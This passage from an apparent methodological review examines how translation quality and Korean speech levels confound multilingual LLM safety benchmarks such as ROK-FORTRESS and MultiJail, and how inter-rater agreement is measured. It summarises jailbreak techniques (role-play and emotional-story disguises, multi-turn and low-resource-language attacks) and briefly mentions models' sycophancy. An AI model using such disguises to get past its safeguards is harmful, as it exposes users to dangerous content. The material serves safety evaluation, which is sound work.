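The severity and type of harm sometimes changed as well. In the printed example, the English prompt insults a racial minority in an American city as lazy, while the adapted Korean prompt insults people from a region of Korea as violent. A model may have had much more safety training on racism than on regional prejudice. That would leave Korean users less protected, but the gap would come from which groups the training covered, not from the language, and a researcher could test for it in English.

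Choi and colleagues did not measure register, but it varied across languages in the example. Both Korean versions end with *sseo jwo* ("write it for me"), which is in the familiar hae level. The adapted Japanese prompt uses the polite *kaite kudasai*, the Khmer one begins with *soum* ("please"), and the Thai one uses a bare verb with no polite particle. So in this example, speech level can't explain the difference between the two Korean prompts, but it could affect a comparison between Korean and Japanese.

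The direct translations may also differ in quality between languages. Among prompts for toxic language, the direct translations had an average detail score of 4.73 in Korean and 0.56 in Japanese. If the English originals were the same, either the Japanese translations lost most of the content or GPT-4.1 scored the two languages very differently. If the originals differed, the languages are not directly comparable. Choi and colleagues describe expert checks of naturalness and intent for the adapted prompts, but not for the direct translations. Some of the rise could therefore come from comparing reviewed prompts with unreviewed ones.

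They conclude that direct translation underestimates risk. That would follow if the adapted prompts resembled what malicious users in each country write. A higher attack success rate alone does not show that they do, because the adapted prompts could be more effective than the ones those users typically write.

### Korean with American and Korean settings

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varies language and setting independently. The benchmark, from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, has 1,235 prompts about threats to national security and public safety. Of these, 565 mention no particular country and exist in English and Korean. The other 670 exist in four versions, which pair each language with an American and a Korean setting.

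Each prompt has up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content that a response might contain. Three LLM judges answer each question by majority vote, and questions about more dangerous content have more weight. A refusal scores 0, and a response that contains all the harmful content in the questions scores 100.

The 14 models mostly gave less harmful responses in Korean. On the prompts that specified no country, 12 models scored lower in Korean than in English, and the average difference was about 10 points. Changing the setting from American to Korean lowered the score by about 4 points on average. When the prompt stayed in English, all 14 models scored lower with the Korean setting.

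The effects of language and setting interact. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the drop in score from switching from English to Korean was 7 to 8 points smaller when the setting was Korean than when it was American. A benchmark that only translated American scenarios would therefore have overstated these models' drop in Korean settings.

The lower scores in Korean could come from how the team developed the prompts. The writers had repeatedly refined their English prompts against mostly American models, using disguises such as role-play and emotional stories. Lee and colleagues suggest that translation may have disrupted the wording that made these disguises work. To test this, they reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences, translated and adapted the requests in the same way, and measured how often models complied.

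| Models | Compliance in Korean compared with English |
|---|---|
| Five closed models | 4.5 points lower |
| Five open models | 6.0 points higher |
| HyperCLOVA X | 15.0 points lower |
| Kanana 2 | 7.1 points lower |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open | almost the same |

The five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, remained more cautious in Korean, while the five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, became less cautious. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety training makes the closed models treat Korean as a sign of risk, and that the open models had looked safer in Korean only because the disguises worked less well.

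The second conclusion has good support, since removing the disguises reversed the direction for the open models. The first is less certain. All the models received the same Korean requests, so a translation flaw alone cannot explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. It could still have contributed if closed models were more sensitive to it, for example if unusually formal wording made them more likely to refuse. The two tests also use different scales. Compliance with the plain requests averaged only 9.6%, which left less room for a large average gap than the harm score did.

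Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and some models also refused these more often in Korean, up to about twice as often. When Lee and colleagues looked only at substantive answers, 12 of the 14 models still scored lower in Korean. This is evidence that the answers themselves were less harmful, in addition to there being more refusals. But if a model refused the most dangerous requests more often in Korean, the requests it answered would be milder, which could produce some of the same pattern.

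Native Korean speakers with translation experience prepared the prompts, and reviewers checked them for fluency, intent and suitable Korean references. The checklist has no item for speech level, so two fluent translators could have used different levels for the same request. This matters especially for role-play prompts, where the character's way of speaking helps disguise the request. Comparisons between American and Korean settings in the same language should be less affected if the translator kept the same speech level in both versions.

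The change of setting could also affect how much relevant information the model has. One substitution replaced Groom Lake, the American site better known as Area 51, with the Anheung Test Site in Korea. Far more people have written about Groom Lake, at least in English. A model may give fewer details about the Korean site because it has less information about it, which would lower its harm score without any increase in caution. The sites' details may also differ in sensitivity, although the scoring gives both versions the same weights.

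Lee and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result from Choi and colleagues on Korean settings. With the language fixed as Korean, local adaptation raised attack success in all four models that Choi and colleagues tested, but a Korean setting lowered the harm score in 11 of the 14 that Lee and colleagues tested. Two models from LG AI Research show the same contrast. Adaptation raised attack success by 10.4 points for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, whereas Korean settings lowered K-EXAONE's harm score by 12 points. These models differ in size and generation, and the teams used different types of harm, different scores and different ways of adapting prompts. Lee and colleagues replaced names and institutions while trying to keep the request the same, but Choi and colleagues rebuilt the request around new local details. Running both sets of prompts on the same models, with one scoring method, would show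 how much of the disagreement comes from the adaptation.

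## Statistical estimates of how much translation quality matters

Published estimates differ on how much of the safety gap between languages comes from bad translation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues find that translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in one measure of cross-language gaps. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) call translation quality the critical factor. The two studies compare different things, and neither measures register separately.

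### An exam model for safety

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical models that exam boards use to separate the ability of pupils from the difficulty of questions. In their version, language models take the test, harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response from model *j* to prompt *i* in language *L* is:

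P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | how safe model *j* is in general |
| δ_jL | how much safer or less safe model *j* is in language *L* than in English |
| β_i | how hard it is to respond safely to prompt *i* in English |
| γ_L | the extra difficulty of language *L*, the same for every prompt |
| τ_iL | the extra difficulty of prompt *i* in language *L*, beyond γ_L |
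| α_i | how sharply prompt *i* separates safer models from less safe ones |

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose α is 1, a model's θ is 2 and a prompt's β is −1. In English, the number inside σ is 3, and the model responds safely 95% of the time. If γ is 0.5 in Korean and the other Korean terms are zero, the probability of a safe response falls to 92%. If this prompt also has a τ of 2 in Korean, the probability falls to 62%.

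τ measures what exam researchers call differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. For example, a maths question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never watched cricket than for equally good mathematicians who play it. A high τ similarly shows that something about a prompt changes between English and the other language, but it doesn't show what.

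### Anchor prompts

The responses alone cannot determine both γ and τ. If a researcher added 0.5 to Korean's γ and subtracted 0.5 from the τ of every Korean prompt, the model would make the same predictions. Anchor prompts, which are assumed to work the same way in every language, solve this problem. Their τ should be close to zero, so any change in their difficulty must come from the language as a whole.

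To choose anchors, Zhang and colleagues first dropped prompts that drew safe responses less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because such prompts provide little information. From the rest, they took the 40 that differed least from English on average across the nine other languages. Their model shrinks τ strongly towards zero for these 40 prompts and more weakly for the others, so that the others can keep a large τ if the data support it.

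The prompts came from MultiJail, a collection of 315 English prompts with translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The team tested 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, from five companies at up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether they were safe.

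The estimates of τ were stable. When Zhang and colleagues split the data in half, the estimates from the two halves had a correlation of 0.90. Including τ also improved the model's predictions of held-out responses. The differences between prompts are therefore real, but language and type of harm together account for only 8% of them.

### A weak correlation and serious errors

Zhang and colleagues compared τ with four automatic measures of translation quality. Prompts with better translations had slightly lower τ, with an average rank correlation of about −0.10. Squaring this correlation gives the 1% figure.

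Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali, apparently one per language, also rated all 945 translations into those languages from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). The correlation between these ratings and τ was even weaker, at −0.01. Yet translations rated 1 or 2 had an average τ of 0.582, compared with 0.125 for those rated 4 or 5.

These results are compatible because only 40 of the 945 translations were bad enough to receive a 1 or 2. If a share *p* of prompts has an average τ that is *d* higher than the rest, the difference adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance of τ, which here is about 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.46², or 0.008. The average absolute value of τ in the three languages was 0.59, so its variance must be at least about 0.33. The badly translated prompts can therefore explain no more than about 3% of the variance. A rank correlation reduces their influence further, because even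 an enormous τ ranks only one place above the next-highest value.

The 1% may also be too low because the automatic measures are imprecise. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and only 0.09 in Chinese. An imprecise measure of quality will correlate weakly with τ even if quality matters a great deal.

A single mistranslated prompt can still mislead anyone who looks at results for individual prompts. The Bengali translation of one English prompt about car theft rendered a slang verb as "warm up". The prompt's τ in Bengali was 8.20, and only 43% of the responses counted as safe. If 95% would have been safe with a correct translation, this error lowered the Bengali average by less than 0.2 percentage points.

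Its effect on the results for theft is much larger. Zhang and colleagues report that theft has the highest average τ of any type of harm among the 100 highest prompt–language pairs, at 4.02 over 18 pairs. But at least eight of those 18 pairs are this same prompt in different languages, and they contribute about 70% of theft's total τ. Without them, the theft average falls to about 2.1, near the bottom of the list. The finding that theft transfers especially badly between languages therefore depends largely on one prompt, which native speakers are known to have rated as badly translated in two languages.

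Mistranslation may not fully explain that prompt's high τ. Its τ was nearly as high in Thai (7.92), where the prompt does not appear among the severe mistranslations. The scoring may also contribute. The scale GPT-5.2 used to judge responses ran from a clear refusal to full compliance with a harmful request, and had no category for a helpful answer to a harmless question. If a mistranslation made a prompt harmless and a model answered it, GPT-5.2 might have counted the answer as unsafe.

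Among the 50 pairs with the highest τ in the three rated languages, six had severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. The six come from only four English prompts, so they are weaker evidence than six independent cases. In one of the other pairs, the Bengali version replaced the word for illegal drugs with the word for medicine.

### Outliers with good translations

Another 30 of the pairs with very high τ had received a perfect rating for translation. Native speakers looked for cultural or conceptual reasons for the high τ. In 12 pairs, they found at least one. Some prompts mentioned things that are unfamiliar outside the United States, such as social security numbers. Five of the 12 also had what Zhang and colleagues call a framing shift, in which the prompt seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in the other language.

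Framing shifts therefore include changes of register, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the five involved one. The study also lacks a comparison group, because the native speakers did not check well-translated prompts with an ordinary τ, where such gaps might be just as common. Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch as only a plausible cause, and the other 18 pairs remain unexplained.

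The ratings measured register only in part. The instructions called for a 3 or 4 when the translation of a casual prompt was too formal. A translation that got a 4 for this reason counts as high quality in the comparison of average τ, along with translations that have no faults. The scores also don't distinguish a 4 for the wrong register from a 4 for an awkward word.

### When every prompt shifts together

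Honorifics are a particular problem for this method because translators and translation systems often use the same register throughout a dataset. Suppose every Korean prompt is too formal, and this makes each one harder to answer safely by the same amount, *c*. The anchors have also shifted by *c*, so they still look normal compared with the other Korean prompts. The statistical model will add *c* to γ, the general difficulty of Korean, and leave every τ unchanged. If the formal wording affects some AI models more than others, part of the shift will go into δ instead. In either case, a search for prompts with high τ will miss the register error.

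A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows that the same problem begins before the shift affects every prompt. They gave some prompts an artificial τ, always in the same direction, and checked how many of these prompts their method selected as anchors.

| Share of prompts that are faulty | Share of anchors that are faulty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 40% | 34% |
| 50% | 60% |

When half the prompts shifted in the same direction, the method did worse than choosing anchors at random. When half the prompts shifted but the shifts were split equally between both directions, only 4% of the anchors were faulty, so the method fails because the shifts share a direction.

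In a Korean set with 80 polite prompts and 20 plain ones, most of the anchors would probably be polite. If politeness affected safety, the polite prompts would set the model's baseline, and the plain ones would get unusual τ values. Removing these outliers would make the set more uniform, but it might delete the only prompts with a suitable register.

Inconsistent register could therefore affect τ, even though a uniform register would not. Korean and Javanese, which both have elaborate honorific systems, had the largest average τ in magnitude, at 0.78 and 0.89. But many other translation faults could produce the same pattern, and no native speaker rated the translations in either language.

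The model could measure the effect of register if the dataset varied it separately. A team could translate every prompt into both haeyo and hae, then treat the two sets as separate languages, each with its own γ. The difference between the two values would estimate the average effect of speech level, and τ would show which prompts departed from that average.

### Better translation, more harmful responses

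Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They used Google Translate to translate the English prompts into the other four languages. To measure translation quality, they translated the prompts back into English and compared the results with the originals, using three automatic scores. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of the words.

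They kept only the translations that scored well above average for their language on all three. This left 47 single prompts from MultiJail and 55 conversations in which the user sends several messages. The single prompts rarely produced harmful responses, and the rate did not differ reliably between languages (*p* = 0.089). The conversations produced harmful responses much more often.

Marx and Dunaiski then had native speakers correct the opening message and continue each conversation themselves. The rates are averages across models.

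| Language | BLEU | Harmful, machine translation | Harmful, native speakers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 0.52 | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 0.50 | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 0.48 | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

For machine-translated conversations, the paper reports correlations between translation quality and harmful responses of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the score used. Correlations this high are implausible for individual conversations, which either succeed or fail, so they are probably correlations between language averages. With only four translated languages, even a correlation of 0.92 has a *p* value of 0.08. The languages also differ in how much training text exists for them and how well the models understand them, and either difference could produce the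 same pattern.

The second part of the study doesn't isolate translation either. Native speakers could adapt their messages to the model's replies, while the machine-translated conversations followed a fixed script. English needed no translation, yet its rate rose by 15 points, more than the rates for isiXhosa and isiZulu did. Afrikaans had the best machine translations, and its rate rose the most. Rates also depended heavily on the individual speaker, ranging from 29% to 79% among the three isiZulu speakers.

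The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the models' low rates of harmful responses in isiXhosa and isiZulu probably reflect a failure of communication more than good safety training. The models gave more unrelated or nonsensical replies in these languages. But poor translation or the models' poor understanding of the languages could have caused this.

This study never varied translation quality while holding the language, the speaker and the conversation constant, so it doesn't establish that translation quality is the dominant factor in the remaining differences between languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites the study for that claim.

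### Why the two studies disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Marx and Dunaiski |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 61 configurations of 16 models | 7 models |
| Languages besides English | 9, including Korean and Javanese | 4 |
| Translations | supplied with MultiJail | Google Translate |
| Test material | 315 single prompts | 47 single prompts, 55 conversations |
| Measures of quality | four automatic measures, native ratings in three languages | BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore after back-translation |
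| Main comparison | prompts within a language | apparently language averages |
| Better translation goes with | slightly safer responses | more harmful responses |

The estimates disagree mainly because they make comparisons at different levels. If all the isiZulu translations were equally bad, a comparison between languages would associate bad translation with a different rate of harmful responses. Zhang and colleagues' model would put the same effect into γ, and τ would show no relationship with translation quality. Their 1% therefore describes only the differences that remain between prompts after the model removes each language's general difficulty, not the share of the whole safety gap that comes from translation.

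The direction of the effect may differ because the test materials differ. A conversation can fail if the model misunderstands any of several messages, and an irrelevant reply counts as not harmful. In the single prompts, mistranslation sometimes hid the harmful intent, which could make a model more willing to answer.

Translation can make a harmful prompt less effective, as Lee and colleagues found when they removed the disguises from their Korean prompts. This weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' arguments against a translation effect, which is that awkward translations should have made the other languages less safe than English, not more. English was the least safe language in 22 of their 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The difference between model families is better evidence against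 a translation effect, since all of them received the same translations, although some may be more sensitive to flaws than others.

Large gaps can also occur when the translations are accurate. In *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), Llama 3.1 responded safely to 55% of prompts about one type of crime in English and 96.5% in German. A manual review found that neither the translations nor the automatic scoring caused the gap. But a German translation can be accurate with either *du* or *Sie*, so an accuracy check doesn't rule out an effect of register.

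### What automatic scores can register

BLEU normally compares a translation with a human reference translation in the same language, so it can detect a changed honorific, but only as a changed word. Suppose the reference for the station request ends in *juseyo*. If words are split at spaces, a translation ending in *jwo* gets a BLEU score of 0.67, and so does one that keeps *juseyo* but asks the way to the hospital. A translation with the right register also loses points if the reference has the wrong one.

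Calculating BLEU after back-translation, as Marx and Dunaiski did, removes even this signal, because back-translation into English loses the honorifics.

COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) notes that such metrics agree with human judgements better than BLEU does, but can miss serious errors in names and numbers. They can also miss differences in formality. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (2023) compared translations made with and without the surrounding text. Context raised COMET scores for every kind of error except formality, where scores hardly changed even though the systems chose the right form more often. The paper suggests that COMET represents formal and informal wording similarly.

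CometKiwi, a version of COMET, compares the translation directly with the source and needs no reference translation, which makes it convenient for new benchmarks. Its score might reflect a verb ending that is unusual in Korean requests, but the English source rarely indicates which speech level is right.

Researchers who want to measure honorifics therefore need a separate score. *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task on Chat Translation* (2024) describes a competition in translating customer-service chats. The organisers used COMET for general quality but scored formality in Korean separately, because standard measures do not directly reflect how well a system handles context. They required formality to be consistent throughout a conversation, which suits a customer-service agent but would penalise some natural shifts between haeyo and hapsyo.

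### Three checks in a study of Safety Cost

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others, and checked their results with automatic scores, native-speaker ratings and back-translation. They compared four models with copies whose weights had been altered to remove the tendency to refuse. Both versions of each model answered harmless questions that look dangerous, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. "Safety Cost" is the altered copy's win rate, so a higher value means that safety training reduced helpfulness more.

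GPT-4o translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The average Safety Cost in these languages was 19.3 percentage points higher than in English for Gemma 3, 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5, almost the same for Llama 3.3, and 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. The abstract's claim that non-English users consistently bear a higher cost fits only two of the four models.

Comparing two versions of one model removes some translation problems because both receive the same prompt, so a confusing sentence should make both answers worse. Translation checks still matter, though, because if polite Korean makes only the safety-trained version more cautious, the Safety Cost will include that effect.

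The first check used CometKiwi and a related score. Average CometKiwi scores ranged from 0.771 for Chinese to 0.831 for Korean. Yoon, Park and Ritter argue that this gap is too small to explain the differences in Safety Cost, but the two measures have different units, so the sizes of their gaps can't be compared. The order of the languages is more informative. Korean had the best translation score, but its Safety Cost was higher than that of English by 20.1 points for Gemma 3 and 12.2 for Qwen2.5. Chinese had the worst translation score and the smallest increases, at 16.1 and 5.6 points. This is evidence against general translation quality as the cause, but the scores provide little information about honorifics.

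For the second check, native speakers rated 50 translated prompts per language, with results for Korean and Chinese only. On five-point scales, the Korean prompts averaged 4.38 for naturalness and 4.76 for faithfulness to the meaning and culture of the original. None received a 1 on either scale, but with a sample of 50, up to about 6% of all the prompts could still deserve one.

As a third check, Yoon, Park and Ritter translated the Chinese, Korean and Thai answers into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again. Across 2,700 comparisons, the safety-trained models' average win rate fell only from 58.7% to 58.1%, which suggests that the language of the answers did not bias the judge much. This check doesn't test whether GPT-4o translated the questions well, since the models had already answered them.

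The native-speaker ratings come closest to testing register, because an unsuitable ending could make a Korean prompt sound unnatural. But plain and polite endings can both sound natural, so a rater who scores prompts one at a time could give every prompt a 5 without noticing that most of the Korean set is polite and most of another language's set is not.

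## How native-speaker raters can check register

Native speakers can catch a wrong verb ending that an automatic score misses, but an overall quality rating won't show whether they noticed it. To check register, a team has to ask raters about it separately and measure how often independent raters agree.

### Four questions about each prompt

Raters can judge a translated prompt's grammatical form, naturalness, fit with the situation and harmfulness. The table applies these criteria to the station request when a Korean speaker makes it to an adult stranger and ends it in *allyeo jwo*.

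| Question | What the rater needs to see | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which form does it use? | the Korean prompt | hae, without *-si-* |
| Is it natural Korean? | the Korean prompt | yes |
| Is it appropriate here? | the prompt and a description of the speaker, listener and setting | no, too familiar |
| Is it as harmful as the original? | the Korean and English prompts | yes, both are harmless |

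A single score for overall quality would not tell the translators what to fix.

Raters should judge form, naturalness and appropriateness before they see the English. Someone who has read the English already knows what the Korean is supposed to mean and may overlook awkward phrasing.

The harm question needs bilingual raters who compare both versions. If Korean speakers rate the Korean prompts and English speakers rate the English ones, a difference in severity ratings may come from the raters' standards. The English and French annotators in the safety institutes' joint exercise disagreed in this way about similar responses.

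### From the brief to the final wording

Survey researchers often translate questionnaires in teams. One widely used framework is TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Several translators write drafts, a reviewer discusses the drafts with them, an adjudicator settles the wording, and the team tests the translation on respondents and records its decisions. With a few additions, the same steps work for test prompts.

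The team first writes a brief describing who is speaking, who is listening and where. For example, the speaker might be an adult customer writing to a company's chatbot for the first time, in a neutral mood. The brief should also specify how much respect the user shows to other people mentioned in the prompt, and list any prompts that need a different voice, such as the one from the DJ who uses slang.

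Two translators then draft every prompt separately. If both use haeyo throughout, the brief is probably clear about register. If one uses haeyo and the other hapsyo, either the brief is vague or both levels suit the situation. Finding this out after 20 prompts rather than 500 leaves fewer drafts to revise. A reviewer merges the drafts and records the reason for each choice.

Meanwhile, the team prepares its raters. A metalinguistically trained rater is a native speaker who has learnt to identify and explain the grammatical and social features of an utterance. A codebook gives all raters the same definitions. For Korean, it would list the endings of each speech level and give instructions for finding a verb's subject before deciding whether *-si-* is missing, and for labelling fragments and mixed levels. It should also let raters answer "cannot tell" or "more than one form is acceptable" so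 that they don't have to guess.

A pilot shows where the codebook is unclear. Schneider, Hwang and colleagues (2018) ran three practice rounds on short passages before the final test in *Comprehensive Supersense Disambiguation of English Prepositions and Possessives*, although they already had a 75-page manual with over 400 example sentences. A register pilot could include some prompts with deliberate errors, such as a single hae ending in an otherwise formal message, to see whether the raters notice them. The team should leave the pilot prompts out of its final agreement figures, because the raters have already discussed them.

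In the main round, raters work alone and see the prompts in random order. They should not know what result the team expects, who or what translated each prompt, or how any model responded to it. Register may still affect their harm ratings, since they can see it and a rude request may seem more threatening. If the set contains the same request in two registers, the team can check whether the harm ratings differ.

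Independence also means that raters should not start from someone else's labels. *Pushback in a Haystack (2026)*, a study of how models respond to users' factual errors, had two native speakers of each of five languages label phrases in 200 lines. The raters had a codebook and a practice phase. But the German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba raters first saw labels that the lead annotator had assigned to a machine translation into English, and changed them where necessary. Two raters who both keep a suggested label count as agreeing, even if neither would have chosen it. Kappa was 0.82 in English, between 0.87 and 0.89 in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and 0.80 in German. The starting labels may have raised the figures outside English.

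Both German speakers rejected the starting label "praise" for *bildhaft* ("vivid") and *praxisnah* ("practical"), which had looked like compliments in English. Starting labels save time, but a team that uses them should also have raters label some prompts from scratch to find out how much the starting labels influence them.

The team calculates agreement from these first labels, before anyone discusses them, because in a discussion raters may give in to a colleague who is senior or more persistent. An adjudicator then goes through the disagreements. Some are slips, such as a missed *-si-*, and some show that the codebook is ambiguous. In other cases both raters are right, and the adjudicator should be able to record both forms as acceptable.

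Finally, the translators revise the faulty prompts and the team has them rated again, preferably by new people, since raters who suggested a correction are likely to approve it. Mixing the revised prompts with unchanged ones keeps the raters from knowing which have been corrected. The raters should also answer the harm question for the revised prompts, because a translator who makes a verb politer may also soften the request.

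### ManyScales

Published translations of psychological questionnaires often leave out parts of this process. Yamada, Kosugi and colleagues (2025), in *A big team study evaluating translations with large language models*, reviewed 407 articles from two Japanese psychology journals and found 80 newly translated scales (sets of questions that measure a trait or attitude). The articles reported back-translation for 55 of the scales, more than one translator for 30, and tests or interviews with respondents after translation for only 12. They hardly ever explained how the translators merged their drafts. Some teams may have done more than they reported.

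The review is part of ManyScales, a project in which 43 researchers compare human and language-model translations of English questionnaires into Japanese. The human translators may use dictionaries and ordinary translation software but not a generative chatbot. At least 50 bilingual researchers or graduate students in psychology will score the translations of each questionnaire without knowing which is which. They will rate fidelity of meaning, naturalness and cultural validity separately on five-point scales, then choose the better version. About 4,800 other native speakers will answer the questionnaires and say how natural and understandable they are.

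ManyScales has no results yet. The plan first covered 24 scales, and the revised version of June 2026 covers 22 and still describes the comparisons as future work. The researchers expected experts to prefer the human translations for fidelity and cultural validity but to find both kinds of translation equally natural.

The plan includes no separate question about register. If one version of a scale used plain endings and the other polite ones, the difference could affect scores for naturalness, cultural validity or both. Still, experts and ordinary respondents will both rate naturalness, so the data could show whether the two groups agree about it.

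### Cohen's kappa and sixty Korean prompts

Two raters who choose labels at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater used each label.

Suppose two raters sort 60 Korean prompts into three speech levels. The numbers are invented.

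| | Rater B: hapsyo | Rater B: haeyo | Rater B: hae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: hapsyo | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Rater A: haeyo | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Rater A: hae | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 48 of the 60 prompts, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Each rater uses each label 20 times, so the probability that they agree by chance is 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.70, which researchers usually regard as substantial agreement.

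But the raters agree on every hae prompt and on only 28 of the 40 polite prompts, so p_o for the polite prompts is 0.70. The raters use the two polite labels equally often, so p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. If the team merged hapsyo and haeyo into one "polite" label, kappa across all the prompts would be 1.00.

A team that only compares polite with familiar prompts can rely on these labels. For a team studying whether models treat hapsyo and haeyo differently, the relevant figure is 0.40. If each prompt has one correct label and the raters make mistakes independently and equally often, agreement on 70% of the polite prompts means that each rater mislabels about 18% of them. Sorting prompts by one rater's labels would then shrink a true ten-point difference in refusal rates between the two forms to about six points.

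### Other ways to correct for chance

Weighted kappa counts some disagreements more heavily than others. Each kind of disagreement is multiplied by a weight, and kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the weighted disagreement observed to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. If the levels are ordered hapsyo, haeyo, hae and each weight is the number of steps between the two raters' labels, weighted kappa for the 60 prompts is 0.78. If each weight is the square of that number, it is 0.85.

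These figures are higher than 0.70 because the raters confused only neighbouring levels, which weighted kappa counts as partial agreement. That makes sense for a five-point rating of naturalness, where 4 and 5 are nearly the same. Speech levels are less suited to equal steps, since the difference between haeyo and hae matters more to most listeners than the difference between hapsyo and haeyo. Weighted kappa would also make the weak result for hapsyo and haeyo even harder to see.

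Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits a project in which six people each rate a third of the prompts. Researchers can weight all disagreements equally or give larger ones more weight. For two raters who label everything, alpha is usually close to the corresponding kappa.

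Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement differently:

p_e = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (q − 1)

In this formula, *q* is the number of labels and π_k is the share of all ratings that use label *k*. AC1 and kappa give similar results when every label is equally common, but they can differ greatly when one label is much more common than the others.

Suppose two raters judge whether 100 prompts sound natural. Both answer "natural" for 90 prompts and "unnatural" for two. They disagree on the other eight, with Rater A finding four of them unnatural and Rater B the other four.

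| Measure | 60 speech levels | 100 naturalness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, equal steps | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unweighted | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Each rater answers "natural" 94% of the time, so under Cohen's definition they would agree on 89% of prompts by chance. An observed agreement of 92% is only slightly higher. Under Gwet's definition, chance agreement is 11%, because Gwet assumes that raters guess only on hard items and that giving nearly all items the same label suggests few are hard.

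The more useful figure depends on what the ratings are for. Between them, the two raters flagged ten prompts as unnatural, but they agreed on only two of them. That is poor agreement if the team wants to find bad translations, and an AC1 of 0.91 doesn't show it. If the team only wants to know roughly how many prompts are natural, the raters agree, since each judged 94% to be natural. Publishing the full table of labels lets readers check both the overlap in flagged prompts and the overall rate.

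### Two volunteers in each of 38 languages

The coefficients differ in real data too. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 38 languages and found that they favoured agreeing with the user more often in languages with little training text. Software translated the prompts and the fixed answers the models chose from. To check the translations, two bilingual volunteers per language, mostly students, answered "agree", "partially agree" or "disagree" on whether each item kept the intended sensitivity and logical structure.

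| Measure | Average over 38 languages |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90.24% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.725 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.724 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.884 |

Given the raw agreement, the kappa of 0.725 implies chance agreement of about 65%, while the AC1 of 0.884 implies about 16%. Shah and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be low when one label is very common, even if raters seldom disagree. That is a fair reason to report AC1, but it doesn't show that AC1 gives the true level of agreement or that the kappa is wrong.

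Shah and colleagues also treat these figures as evidence that poor translation did not cause the differences in model behaviour. Agreement alone can't show that, because every coefficient in the table also rises when two raters both answer "disagree" to a bad translation. The gap between kappa and raw agreement suggests that the most common label made up a little under 80% of the ratings. If that label was "agree", raters expressed some reservation in about a fifth of their ratings. This is a rough inference from averages, but it shows why the share of each label matters more for judging translation quality than agreement does.

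An average over 38 pairs of raters can also hide languages with low agreement. Shah and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.702 to 0.749 for the mean kappa. If they calculated this interval from the variation between languages, the kappas for individual languages would mostly lie between about 0.58 and 0.87. The workload was also heavy, since a volunteer had to rate 150 items in each of 33 topics. At 20 seconds per item, those 4,950 items would take more than 27 hours.

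The question combined sensitivity with logical structure and did not mention register, so both raters could answer "agree" whether a Hindi prompt used *tum* or *aap*.

### Raters agree more on form than on appropriateness

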